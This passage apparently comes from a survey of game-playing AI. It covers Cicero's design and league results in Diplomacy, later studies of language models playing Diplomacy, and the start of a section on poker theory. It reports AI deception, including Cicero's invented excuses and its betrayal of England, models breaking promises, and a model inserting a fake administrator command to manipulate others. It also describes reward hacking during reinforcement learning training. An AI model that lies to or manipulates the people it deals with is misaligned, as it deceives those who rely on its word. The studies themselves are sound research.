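In another game, Zijlstra played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres, which players usually treat as an act of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly supported Austrian units that did not need help. He took this as an offer of alliance and left himself a little exposed. Diplodocus then launched a crippling attack. In a different game, Diplodocus played England and abandoned its entire homeland, the only place it could build new units. It later recaptured territory there and finished in a very strong position.

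Dharna and colleagues attribute such play to training that rewards the average result, while people tend to keep a margin of safety. One of the tournament's reviewers had also found Diplodocus-Low too ready to gamble. We can't tell from one player's memories of striking games how often the gambles paid off, but a program anchored to human play could still surprise an expert, and Zijlstra changed his own play as a result. When attacked, he now heads sooner for safe areas such as Scandinavia and Iberia instead of defending his home centres. He still avoids the full German opening, even though he suspects it would raise his average score, because he hates the idea of throwing away a game he could have done well in.

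## Cicero: a language model tested against people in Diplomacy

A program that exchanges private messages has two tasks that Diplodocus did not have. It must use what other players tell it without treating all of it as true, and write messages that help its own plans. Cicero, which Meta AI (2022) announced in November 2022, does both. A language model writes its messages, and a separate planner chooses its orders.

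### One turn of a negotiation

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the system with a position in which Cicero plays France and is stuck in a fight with England. Both would gain from a truce, which Cicero has just proposed. It would free England to deal with Russia, and France to deal with Italy.

Before writing a message like this, Cicero predicts what every player will order. A language model trained on human games takes the map, the recent orders and Cicero's own conversations as input, and assigns probabilities to possible sets of orders. Its predictions are easy to manipulate. In one test position, the model put the probability that England would convoy an army to Norway at about 94 per cent. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to convoy the army to Belgium instead. England had not agreed to this, but the model raised the probability of a convoy to Belgium to 85 per cent. Players in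 human games tend to send such thanks only after a real agreement, so the model had learned to treat the thanks as evidence of one.

The planner, a variant of piKL anchored to these predictions, reduces this weakness by favouring orders that would earn the player a higher score. Cicero does this without labelling messages as true or false. If England promises to withdraw but would gain a great deal by attacking, the planner assigns an attack a higher probability than the conversation alone would suggest.

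Because conversations are private, Cicero runs the planner separately for each opponent. Otherwise, its prediction for Italy could depend on a promise that only England had heard. For each pair, the planner runs 256 rounds over up to 35 sets of orders per player, while a faster policy that ignores messages supplies orders for the other five powers. Those five powers may have made deals with one another that Cicero cannot see, so it samples 1,000 combinations of their orders and gives more weight to orders that tend to occur together.

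Cicero then chooses its own orders by a similar trade-off between the expected score and how likely a person would be to give those orders after the same conversations. The weight on matching human play, λ, is only 0.003. If the conversations make one set of orders ten times as likely as another, Cicero will still choose the less likely set if it raises Cicero's expected share of the final score by more than 0.003 × ln 10, or about 0.7 percentage points.

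Cicero then turns the plan into an *intent*, a list of orders for itself and for the player who will receive the message. Its own orders are the ones it currently plans to play. For the recipient, it picks the orders that would help Cicero most, from among those that the recipient might plausibly play and that a person might plausibly discuss at this point. The intent also includes likely orders for the following turn, which come from a model that imitates people.

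The dialogue model takes the intent, the map and the conversation as input and writes a message to match. In one position where Cicero played England, the model asked France for support when the intent was to convoy an army to Belgium, and offered France support when the intent was to help France take Belgium. Filters then reject messages that make no sense, contradict the intent or reveal too much.

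When a reply arrives, Cicero plans again. In the truce example, Bakhtin and colleagues compare three possible replies from England:

- England agrees to leave the English Channel if France pulls back its fleet. Cicero now puts the chance of an English retreat at 85 per cent. It withdraws the fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast.
- England refuses because it does not trust France. Cicero puts the chance of an English attack at about 90 per cent, keeps its armies on the coast and sends the fleet to attack Edinburgh.
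- England agrees, but only if France also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero withdraws the fleet and leaves the armies where they are, because moving them would make it too vulnerable.

Cicero's messages are honest in a narrow sense, because each one starts from orders that Cicero plans to play at the time. But it can leave out an attack it is planning. It can also change its plan after making a promise, and at the end of the turn it plays the orders it calculated last. In a Reddit question-and-answer session, where the team posted as MetaAI_Official, Andrew Goff, an expert player on the team, said that Cicero lied only by accident.

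Players had only five minutes to negotiate, and Cicero needed 10 to 30 seconds to generate a message, so the researchers gave each of the six conversations its own machine and used another to update Cicero's orders. Cicero restarted work on a message only when the intended recipient wrote, because restarting all six conversations after every incoming message might have prevented it from ever finishing a message. As a result, a message to Italy might not reflect what England had said a few seconds earlier.

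Another model determined whether Cicero should write to a player. It was trained on data from ordinary players, but the top 5 per cent of players send almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average. The researchers therefore added rules that made Cicero write more often, for example to every player at the start of each turn in the first two years of the game.

### How the dialogue model learned to follow a plan

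The training data came from 125,261 games on webDiplomacy. Players exchanged a total of 12.9 million messages in 40,408 of those games. The researchers fine-tuned R2C2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters trained on internet text, to predict each message from the conversation so far, the map, recent orders and the sender's rating on a scale from 1 to 5. During play, they always set the rating to 5 so that the model would imitate the better players.

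A model trained this way imitates what people write, whether or not it suits Cicero's plan. To make the plan control the message, the researchers had to label every message in the training data with an intent. The players' final orders make poor labels, because players change their plans during a conversation and sometimes lie. In one exchange from the paper, England offers to support the French army in Belgium. France replies that the army is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support that move. Labelling England's first message with the final orders would have paired an offer to defend Belgium with an attack on Holland.

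They trained an *intent model* to infer which orders each message was about. First, they removed the 5 per cent of turns in which a player had most probably lied, based on how likely the other player would be to start the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". The model learned to predict orders from the remaining conversations. To label a message, the researchers cut the conversation off at that point and added two invented messages in which both players said they had entered their orders. The model then predicted what the players would have done if they had stopped negotiating there. In the example above, the intent for England's first message is that the French army stays in Belgium with English support.

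Bakhtin and colleagues checked the method on 194 messages they had labelled by hand. A basic version of the intent model included the right orders 77 per cent of the time. Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy conversations raised this to 87 per cent, adding the invented agreements raised it to 93 per cent, and removing probable lies raised it to 97 per cent.

During play, the planner supplies the intent instead. The dialogue model still writes as people do in such situations, but the plan it writes about can be better than one most people would have found.

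### Which parts learned from text and which from self-play

| Part of Cicero | What it learned from | Reads messages? |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue model | Internet text, then players' messages with inferred intents | Yes |
| Model that predicts orders from conversations | Human games with messages | Yes |
| Message filters (16 classifiers) | Players' messages and faulty versions of them | Yes |
| Model that determines whether to write | When players sent messages | Yes |
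| Estimates of the final score, and the fast policy | Self-play, starting from and anchored to human orders | No |

The language models learned only by imitation. Self-play improved the planner's estimates of which positions are good, but it involved no conversation, because simulating one for every turn would have taken an enormous amount of computation.

The researchers indirectly included the effects of conversation in self-play. People who have made a deal give orders that fit together, such as a French attack and the German support for it. A model that predicts all seven players' orders jointly learns these combinations even without messages as input. The researchers used such a model as the anchor during self-play, so that the simulated players kept coordinating as people do.

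To test this, they compared the new score estimates with those from Diplodocus's training method, which treats each player's orders as independent. A program playing against six that coordinated their orders scored 55 per cent with the new estimates and 47 per cent with the old ones. Among programs that acted independently, the new estimates did worse, scoring 22 per cent against 26 per cent. The new estimates therefore seem to help specifically when other players can make deals.

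### Tests of the messages

Two expert players on the team rated messages for 126 positions they had chosen as interesting. The players did not know which version of the model had written each message. The table shows the percentage of messages that passed each test.

| Information given to the dialogue model | Fits the map | Fits the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62 | 76 | 21 |
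| Conversation and map | 84 | 83 | 29 |
| Conversation, map and intent | 87 | 93 | 37 |

Adding the map did the most to make messages fit the position. Adding the intent mainly helped them fit the plan, raising the number that did so from 105 to 117 out of 126, while the number that fitted the position rose only from 106 to 110. Messages counted as "high quality" if they were notably better than an average player's, so 37 per cent is a better result than it may seem.

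Even with all this information, roughly one message in ten failed each of the first two tests. In USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* (2022), Jonathan Gratch, who studies negotiation programs, takes this as a sign that Cicero was "saying a lot of crap". But the experts rated the messages before they were filtered, so players in a real game would have seen fewer bad ones.

Sixteen classifiers that detect nonsense did most of the filtering. The researchers trained them to distinguish players' messages from faulty ones, made by swapping place names, changing numbers or having a weak model invent the end of a sentence after "because". On a test set of 362 messages, the classifiers together caught 83 per cent of the nonsense but also rejected many acceptable messages. In the live games, they removed 53 per cent of the dialogue model's messages. Such filters can make conversation bland,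 because short messages like "ok" are rarely wrong, but the median length of messages fell by only 7 per cent in a test.

A second filter looked for messages that contradicted the intent. It estimated how likely Cicero's planned orders would seem before and after the message, and rejected the message if the probability fell too far. In validation games, the filter caught 65 per cent of the contradictions but also rejected 24 per cent of the other messages. In live play, it removed 19 per cent of generated messages.

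A third filter dealt with messages that were accurate but unwise, such as telling a player which province Cicero was about to attack. Cicero predicted how the recipient would respond to each of eight candidate messages and what score would follow. If the choice mattered enough, it discarded the worst three and picked at random from the rest. When experts compared kept and discarded messages and had a preference, they chose the kept one 62 per cent of the time and the discarded one 38 per cent.

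Simple rules also removed 10 per cent of a sample of 1,330 messages from the live games for being too short and 4 per cent for repetition, but only four messages for offensive or rude language. The researchers blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet", because the model had learned from players' small talk to invent a personal life.

Some mistakes still got through. In a test game, Cicero played Austria and asked Italy to move an army to Venice. Later in the same conversation, Cicero objected to the move, and the Italian player pointed out that Cicero had suggested it.

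### Simulated games

Bakhtin and colleagues also removed parts of Cicero and tested each version in 280 simulated games. The table shows the average percentage score when one copy of the program listed in the first column played against six copies of the opponent. An equal share among the seven players is 14.3 per cent. The imitation program chooses both its orders and its intents by copying people.

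| One copy of | Six imitation programs | Six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0 | 14.3 |
| Cicero without intents or filters | 35.5 | 14.5 |
| Cicero sending about four times as many messages | 50.4 | 15.7 |
| Cicero without messages, sent or read | 10.8 | 10.5 |
| Cicero without self-play score estimates | 25.8 | 8.2 |
| Imitation program | 14.3 | 4.5 |

Planning improved Cicero's results. Cicero scored more than twice an equal share against six imitation programs, and a lone imitation program did very badly against six Ciceros. Replacing the self-play estimates with ones learned only from human games also lowered the score against both kinds of opponent.

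The results for messages are harder to interpret. Against imitation programs, the number of messages seems to have mattered far more than their content. In human games, players who exchange many friendly messages usually cooperate, so the imitation programs cooperated with anyone who wrote to them often. This explains why removing the intents and filters did not worsen Cicero's results, even though the experts found that intents improved the messages.

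When Cicero played against other copies of itself, sending four times as many messages made almost no difference to its score. A copy that neither sent nor read messages scored about 4 points below an equal share, with a standard error of 1 point, so conversation probably helped. But the result does not show whether the copy did worse because it could not persuade others or because it did not hear their plans.

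### The league

From 19 August to 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 different people in an online league on webDiplomacy. Each negotiation period lasted five minutes, and games ended after at most eight game years, so a game took under two hours. Players could not see one another's usernames. Over 72 hours of play, Cicero sent 5,277 messages, or about 130 a game by Meta AI's count.

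Cicero's average score was 25.8 per cent. The seven scores in a game add up to 100 per cent, so its six opponents had to average 12.4 per cent. "More than double the average human score" is correct, but Cicero scored only 1.8 times an equal share.

Cicero ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game, a widely quoted result that can be checked against the scores in the supplement. It came fourth of 46 in that group. Among all 83 participants it came tenth, but six of the nine people ahead of it had played only once. It was second of the 19 who played at least five games, behind a person who averaged a score of 35 per cent over 11 games. Within the league, Cicero also won an eight-game tournament that had 21 participants and counted each player's best three games.

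Scores in Diplomacy vary widely from game to game. In the tournament without messages, Diplodocus's average score over 50 games had a standard error of about 4 points, so the error for Cicero's 40 games is probably a little larger. That error is small enough to conclude that Cicero was better than the average player in the league, but too large to determine exactly where it ranked among the best.

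### Disclosure and privacy

The people in the league did not know they were playing against a program. The website tells users that it takes part in AI research and that some types of game include AI players, but nobody told the participants about Cicero. The researchers wanted to see whether it could pass as human, and they expected people to treat a known program differently. In an earlier experiment without messages, several players said they had tried to identify the program so they could attack it.

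No message during the 40 games suggested that a player had recognised Cicero as a program, but one person mentioned in a chat after a game that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot. The researchers kept Cicero out of these post-game chats and rejected the idea of having a person write for it. Goff, writing as MetaAI_Official, explained that every solution had felt like faking it.

After the trial, the team told all participants about Cicero, gave them a way to contact the researchers and asked for their consent before publishing their conversations. This was debriefing rather than informed consent, because players could not decline to take part beforehand. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that related methods could help a program manipulate or defraud people, and call for more research on safeguards before anyone uses these methods in real applications.

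To protect players' privacy, webDiplomacy removed account identities from the 12.9 million training messages and used a program to redact personal information before sharing them with the researchers. The program caught everything that people had redacted by hand in a check of 100 games. The researchers did not release the messages.

### What the result can show

The league is stronger evidence than Cicero's results against other programs, because it tested Cicero against people who had their own goals and no reason to help it. But the league's faster format suited Cicero. The team had originally aimed for games with 24 hours per turn, but switched because such games can take months. Players in those games write longer messages and have more time to question a mistake. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that time pressure helped Cicero pass as human, since people in a hurry also contradict themselves.

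The pool of players was also limited. Of the 82 opponents, 37 played only one game against Cicero, too few to learn its habits. The team said the league included both newcomers and people who had done well in other tournaments. In a Reddit thread that edwardzachary785 started, a player who claimed two wins over Cicero in three games said that the participants' skill varied widely and that none were from the very top of the game. That is one person's impression, and the player later added that some participants were "pretty good".

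The league also cannot show how much Cicero's messages contributed to its score, as Gratch pointed out at the time. To find out, the researchers would have needed to enter the same planner without messages, or with messages unconnected to its plans, but they tested neither version on people. Writing as MetaAI_Official, they explained that such a player would probably frustrate the others, who would refuse to cooperate and soon recognise it as a program. This concern is reasonable, and it would also complicate the experiment, since a silent player might lose because it could not coordinate, or only because its silence looked suspicious.

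For a rough comparison, Diplodocus used similar planning and scored about 27 per cent among people in the game without messages, close to Cicero's 25.8 per cent. Good planning can evidently produce a score this high without language. But the other players could not talk either, so this result does not show how a silent Diplodocus would have done against people who were making deals with one another.

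In the supplement, Bakhtin and colleagues compared the orders that Cicero would have given at the start of each league turn, before any messages, with its final orders. They counted how often Cicero and another player coordinated, meaning that one supported a move and the other made it. This would have happened 2.1 times per game with the early orders, and it happened 2.6 times with the final ones. The conversations therefore changed Cicero's orders in ways that fitted what other players did. The comparison doesn't show how often Cicero changed the other players' minds, or how many points the extra coordination was worth.

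Human players in the same games made 3.5 such moves, so on this measure Cicero cooperated less effectively than the people it outscored. This is in tension with Meta AI's statement that people often preferred working with Cicero to working with other people, though an ally may be pleasant to deal with and still coordinate less. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, concluded that Cicero's success came mainly from strategy.

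## Diplomacy after Cicero: studies of messages and games between models

The league did not show how much Cicero's messages contributed to its score. Since then, researchers have run new games in which people labelled the lies they told and those they suspected from others. Other researchers have had general-purpose models play the full game against one another, including the messages.

### New games between people and Cicero

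Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. They recruited the players from Diplomacy forums, paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours, and told them in advance that they would face a program. Each negotiation lasted ten minutes, twice as long as in the league.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Its copies held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. For each of the seven powers, Cicero also finished with more supply centres on average than people did. The gap was widest for Austria (7.9 centres against 1.0) and narrowest for Italy (4.1 against 3.9).

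To study the conversations, the researchers asked human players to enter their planned orders before each negotiation began. For Cicero, they used the intents that guided its messages. The human players also marked every message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and every message they received as true or a lie. The researchers trained a parser to turn messages into statements about orders, such as "Germany will move its fleet from Skagerrak to Sweden".

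This gave them two measures. A player breaks a commitment by promising an order and not giving it. A player persuades another by suggesting an order *a* that the other had not planned but then gives:

*a* ∉ planned orders and *a* ∈ final orders

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment, % | Persuasion attempts that succeeded, % |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5 | 21.1 |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2 | 8.6 |
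| Cicero to person | 0.8 | 10.9 |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6 | 7.0 |

People and Cicero tried to persuade equally often, in about 8 per cent of messages, but people succeeded with other people about twice as often as Cicero did. The persuasion figures are more reliable than those for broken commitments, because 81 per cent of the cases of persuasion that the software flagged were real, compared with only about half of the broken commitments. The software also missed promises that did not name a particular move, such as an agreement to form an alliance.

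Cicero's success rate may be lower partly because people ignore good advice when they suspect that it comes from a program, and not only because of its writing. By the end of a game, players identified Cicero with an average F-score of 0.81, where 1 would mean that they found every program and accused no people. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a player who called everyone else a program would score 0.80 in a game with three people and four Ciceros. The average did rise during the game, from 0.58 after the first turn, and players who had met Cicero before did better than newcomers.

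Players marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies, and 45 of their messages to other people. These were roughly 5 and 2 per cent of the messages sent to each, since players wrote to Cicero more than twice as often. They suspected lies in 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages and 7.1 per cent of other people's, but recognised only five of the 45 lies that people told one another.

A separate experiment tested whether messages help Cicero when it plays against copies of itself. In each of 180 games, three copies could send messages and four could not. Depending on the game, the three sent ordinary messages, only the parts of those messages about orders, or random messages from old games. The best kind of message added 0.2 supply centres compared with random ones, and the margin of error included zero. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres.

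Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero is good because it "knows what moves to make" and that it does not react much to what other players tell it. People who tried to persuade it rarely succeeded, which supports him, although the truce example showed that a reply can change Cicero's plan. The study gives good evidence that tactics account for most of Cicero's strength. It does not show that messages are useless against people, because nobody played against a silent Cicero, and a program that is hard to persuade is a poor test of what persuasion can achieve.

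### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled Cicero's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They had practical as well as ethical reasons, since an ally can coordinate more easily with Cicero when its messages reflect its real plan. In Screenshot's *Meta’s new AI can deceive and beat humans*, Noam Brown, one of the researchers, said that they filtered out the most extreme deception, but that the bot would sometimes "strategically leave out information".

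In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) searched the transcripts of Cicero's games and concluded that it was "an expert liar". They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth. A system can meet this definition without having beliefs or intentions of its own.

Their main example comes from a game that Cicero won as France. It agreed with Germany that Germany would move into the North Sea. It then promised England support if anyone attacked there, and afterwards told Germany that England believed the promise. In another game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to betray it. In a third example, a technical failure kept Cicero offline for ten minutes, and it later told a player that it had been on the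 phone with its girlfriend.

Goff, as MetaAI_Official, gave the designers' defence that Cicero's messages matched its plans when it sent them and that the plans changed later. This could explain the attack on Russia. Park and colleagues reply that it can't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero had already agreed to that attack when it made its promise to England.

The LessWrong essay *We need to talk about Cicero* rejects the defence that Cicero meant each message when it sent it. This could be true in principle if Cicero switched plans between every pair of messages, but the essay calls that an absurd way to think about deception, because a player who relied on the promise would be harmed just the same. It also points out that people who honestly change their minds usually tell those affected, which Cicero did not do.

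Researchers can't tell from a transcript what Cicero planned when it wrote to England. They would need the intent behind that message. A third possibility is that the promise did not correspond to any plan. An intent is a list of orders, so it can't express a promise to help England if someone attacks. The dialogue model may have added the condition because people often write such things to a neighbour.

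In Dharna and colleagues' collection, Markus Zijlstra, the expert player who worked on Cicero, describes a similar gap. Once Cicero had decided to attack a player, its candidate messages were honest about the attack, so the filter for unwise messages rejected them and Cicero sent no message. On the next turn it often wrote something like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time", and claimed that it would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra thinks it learned this excuse from people, who often use it after a silence. Players usually accepted it unless Cicero had already used it on them.

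That excuse was false, and no change of plan explains it. The designers had tied Cicero's messages to its future orders, but they had no comparable control over what it said about the past or about itself. Cicero could tell the story about the girlfriend for the same reason. Bakhtin and colleagues, who say that Cicero's messages usually matched its plans, and Park and colleagues, who say that it misled people, can therefore both be right.

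Neither side's examples show how often this happened. Wongkamjan and colleagues provide the best estimate. By their measure, Cicero broke commitments to people about half as often as people broke them to one another. The measure counts only promised orders, so it would miss the invented excuse and a deliberate silence.

People also disagree about how much any of this matters outside the game. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On the Diplomacy AI* compares Cicero's betrayals to a computer opponent in the video game *Civilization* attacking despite a peace treaty, and thinks it makes little sense to call the betrayals deception. The comparison fits Cicero's broken agreements better than its excuses, because a peace treaty in *Civilization* is a game mechanic, while the excuses were the kind of lies people tell outside games.

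### Which negotiation tactics go with success

In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used the webDiplomacy records that Cicero learned from to study how people negotiate. They sorted messages by eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information about other players, reasoning, building rapport, apologising, complimenting, reassuring and expressing personal thoughts. They had a language model with 8 billion parameters label the messages from about 4,000 games, after checking its labels against their own on a sample of 128.

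Players who used any of these tactics tended to gain more supply centres that year. Discussing moves had the strongest link, with a correlation of 0.24, or about 6 per cent of the variation in gains. A statistical model that used all the tactics predicted whether a player would gain centres with 61 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Eventual winners also used the tactics more than losers who held the same number of centres.

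It is hard to tell whether good negotiation wins centres or a promising position leads to more negotiation, since a player in such a position has more offers to make and more people who want to talk. The amount a player wrote was also closely related to their use of every tactic, so much of the pattern may reflect how active the player was.

The researchers then gave three language models 1,000 situations from these games and had them reply to the other player's last message. All three shared personal thoughts and offered reassurance less than people do. The model furthest from human style had been trained to imitate another model's reasoning, mostly about mathematics and code. Fine-tuning on 18,420 messages by people who later gained centres brought all three models closer to human style, especially in rapport, compliments and apologies.

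Li and colleagues did not have the fine-tuned models play any games, so nobody knows whether the change made them better negotiators. There is some reason to doubt that it did, because Cicero's dialogue model learned from millions of human messages, and people still persuaded one another twice as often as Cicero persuaded them.

### Untrained models in the full game

A general-purpose model can play Diplomacy only if something describes the map to it and passes on its orders. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) introduces a program that does both, called a harness. It lets any language model play the full game without special training.

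Each turn, the harness describes the board in text. For every unit, it lists the neighbouring provinces, the nearest enemy units and the nearest supply centres the model does not own. It also gives the model its goals, its private diary, the orders from recent turns and its rating of every other power on a five-step scale from enemy to ally. The models exchange messages for several rounds and then choose from a list of legal orders. If a model fails to answer or gives an invalid order, the harness prompts it again and eventually makes the unit hold.

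The researchers describe tests of 16 models and list scores for 12. The model under test always played France, against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. Each model played 20 games, which ended in 1925 at the latest. The score was

score = years survived + supply centres + years left after a win,

with the last term counting only for a winner. If years count from 1900, as the published scores imply, a model that survives to 1925 with 10 centres scores 25 + 10 = 35. One that wins in 1920 with 18 centres scores 25 + 18 + 5 = 48.

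OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 41.2, followed by Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 40.6. The lowest score was 29.4, for a model with 12 billion parameters. Larger models generally did better, but Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, scored 38.1 and Qwen3, with 235 billion, only 35.4. Between 6 and 14 per cent of the models' orders were invalid, even though the harness had listed the legal ones.

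A full game with 24-billion-parameter models costs about $1. The 20 benchmark games cost $15 for Mistral-Small and $250 for o3. To test smaller changes cheaply, the researchers also replayed a single turn 30 to 120 times. Each replay required about one-eightieth as much text as a full game.

### How much depends on the prompt

With the basic prompt, the models were too passive. Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold 58.9 per cent of the time, though holding rarely gains anything. Duffy and colleagues wrote three increasingly aggressive prompts, the last of which told the model that its units were "conquistadors, not castle guards". The share of hold orders fell to 24.1 per cent. Devstral-Small, playing France, won nine games out of ten with the last prompt, up from three with the basic one.

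Orders were also more likely to succeed when the prompt repeated the possible moves in a short list, included 12 worked examples, or left out the orders from earlier turns, which the models tended to copy. Prompts affect scores so much that a low score with one prompt is weak evidence of the best a model can do. The researchers used the basic prompt for their benchmark because they wanted to measure each model's usual behaviour.

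They also tried to measure persuasion. In one position, every other power considered Turkey an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had to improve those relationships in a single round of negotiation. Mistral-Small played all the other powers. Lies and apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. The largest shifts came when Turkey inserted a fake administrator's command telling the recipient to obey. A person probably wouldn't take such a message seriously, so this result is evidence of Mistral-Small's weaknesses and shows very little about negotiation.

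Another test counted broken promises. One language model identified the promises the tested model made as France, and another judged whether its next orders kept them. The tested models broke between 35 per cent (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51 per cent (Kimi-K2) of their promises. They broke promises of support most often, at least 65 per cent of the time, and promises to stay neutral least often. The researchers interpret this pattern as a sign that the models considered how much keeping a promise would hurt their position, but incompetence could explain part of it. Staying neutral requires no action, while a support order is easy to get wrong, and a model that tried to help but wrote an invalid order would count as breaking its promise.

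The researchers also compared o3 and Kimi-K2 without messages. In those games, o3 led by 3.1 points, compared with 0.65 when the models could talk. The researchers suggest that o3's good relationships made it less likely to attack its allies. That is possible, but only the 3.1-point lead was statistically significant, and they did not test whether the two leads differed.

### Other rules, and models trained for the game

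Ordinary Diplomacy rewards conquest, so when a model doesn't cooperate, it's hard to know whether it can't or has no reason to. Welfare Diplomacy, a 2023 variant, gives players points for supply centres that they don't use to maintain units, so everyone can do well by disarming. Prompted language models achieved high total welfare, but an aggressive player could exploit them. SPIN-Bench (2025) tests models on planning problems and games, including Diplomacy. The models handled short plans reasonably well but did much worse when they had to plan far ahead or coordinate with others.

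Researchers have also tried to make language models better at Diplomacy. Richelieu, a 2024 system, builds a memory of past situations by playing against itself and consults it when planning and negotiating, so it needs no data from human games. Its developers tested it against other programs, including Cicero. DipLLM did better than Cicero, but in the version of the game without messages.

Yan, Yu and colleagues later ran a larger experiment, reported in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They used Duffy and colleagues' harness to train Qwen3-235B on the full game by reinforcement learning. The training cost about $30,000 and used GRPO, the method that Hwang and colleagues had applied to chess puzzles. The model earned 1 point for each supply centre it gained and lost 1 for each it gave up. It also received smaller rewards for other things,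 including 0.02 points for each message it sent during negotiations.

The researchers analysed two training runs, each with 3,200 recorded games, and the model improved in only one. Over that run, it increasingly corrected its own reasoning, asked other players questions and wrote as Napoleon, with royal titles. It also learned to do more of what the reward encouraged in similar situations where doing so earned no reward. This is a form of *reward hacking*, which means collecting reward in ways the designers did not intend. Rewarding each message creates a risk of this, because a model can learn to write more without negotiating better.

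Yan and colleagues were mainly interested in how behaviour changes during training, and they did not test the model against people or Cicero. When they added some of their findings to the prompt of an untrained model, its score rose by 14.2 per cent.

### Has a language model matched Cicero among people?

Games between models are easy to run and repeat, so they are useful for comparing prompts, counting invalid orders or seeing how training changes behaviour. They can't show that a model would do well with people. DORA excelled against copies of itself but was mediocre among people, even in a version of the game without messages. Unlike DORA, a language model starts with human language and some human conventions, but if six copies of Mistral-Small accept its offers, that still doesn't show whether a person would.

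No language model without a separate planner appears to have matched Cicero's result against people in a published trial of full Diplomacy. Most of the models in these studies date from 2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since, so the lack of such a trial is not evidence that current models would fail.

The nearest evidence comes from *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a simpler game than Diplomacy. The game is based on *Risk* and has four players, 12 territories, private negotiations and non-binding promises. Each player has a secret objective and sees only the territories it controls and those next to them. The researchers kept the map small so that results would depend less on tactical calculation than in Diplomacy.

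Forty students and staff from the researchers' university played a total of 82 games, each against three language models. People won 41.5 per cent, compared with an equal share of 25 per cent. The researchers then replaced the person with a model in the same starting positions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6 per cent, about the same as people, while the six models tested averaged 22 per cent. A general-purpose model with no separate planner can therefore match people at a game of negotiation, although these people were volunteers who had played at most six games, unlike the many experienced players Cicero faced, and Gemini played only against other models.

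People and models also negotiated differently. People reached a deal in 83.5 per cent of their negotiations and the six models in 94 per cent. In about 40 per cent of their deals, the models promised to send troops to help another player, while people did so in about 6 per cent. Gemini kept 78 per cent of its agreements and people kept 65 per cent. Being too agreeable seems to have hurt the models' results, because prompts that told them to bargain harder raised their win rate from 22.2 to 30.9 per cent, and prompts that encouraged deception raised it to 32.7 per cent.

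A model that could not negotiate won only 12.3 per cent of the time, so negotiation clearly mattered in this game. The effect was far larger than the one Wongkamjan and colleagues found when they varied the messages between copies of Cicero. One likely reason is that O'Neill and colleagues had deliberately made tactics easier, so good planning gave less of an advantage. In full Diplomacy, a language model would have to do much of the planning that Cicero does before its skill at making deals could decide the game.

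## Theory: what changes when cards are hidden

Because poker players can't see each other's cards, a player's best action depends on how the opponent bets with each hand they might hold. As a result, playing the most likely move based on recorded games and searching ahead from the current position can both fail in poker, though they work well in chess.

### Information sets, ranges and exploitability

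An *information set* is a group of game states that the player to act cannot tell apart. In chess, each information set contains a single state. At the start of a two-player hand of Texas hold'em, a player who has looked at their own two cards knows that the opponent holds two of the other 50, which leaves 1,225 possibilities, all in one information set. The player must follow the same policy in every state of the set, as Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues note in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007), which introduced a standard method for solving games with hidden information.

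The possibilities in an information set are rarely equally likely, so a player needs to estimate the opponent's *range*, the probability of each possible hand. Players also have to consider their own range, because an opponent can't respond to the cards a player holds, only to all the hands that player would have bet with.

A *mixed strategy* is a policy that chooses at random between actions in fixed proportions, such as betting one time in three. An *equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing policy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, such as poker between two people with no fee to the house, an equilibrium policy guarantees its player the value of the game, *v*, on average. The *exploitability* of a policy measures how far it falls short of that guarantee:

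exploitability of σ = *v* − (average result of σ against the opponent best adapted to beat it)

An equilibrium policy has an exploitability of zero. Exploitability is measured against an opponent who knows the policy completely, so it describes the worst case rather than the likely result of a match.

### Why chess needs no randomness

A player with unlimited time could solve chess by starting from finished games and working backwards. In a position one move from the end, the player to move picks the move with the best result, and that result becomes the position's value. Repeating this step gives a value to the starting position. The calculation is far too long to carry out, but it shows that an optimal policy exists and that it can always play the same move in a given position. An opponent who knows the policy gains nothing, because the values are already calculated against the best replies.

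Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, found that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo was mainly interested in how quickly a player can force a win, and that he did not work backwards in the 1913 paper that textbooks often credit with this argument. They credit László Kalmár, writing in 1928–29, with clearly stating the modern result: in every position, either one side can force a win or both sides can force at least a draw.

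The backward calculation fails when an information set contains several states, because the best action may differ from state to state and the player can't choose a different one for each.

### A bet of half the pot

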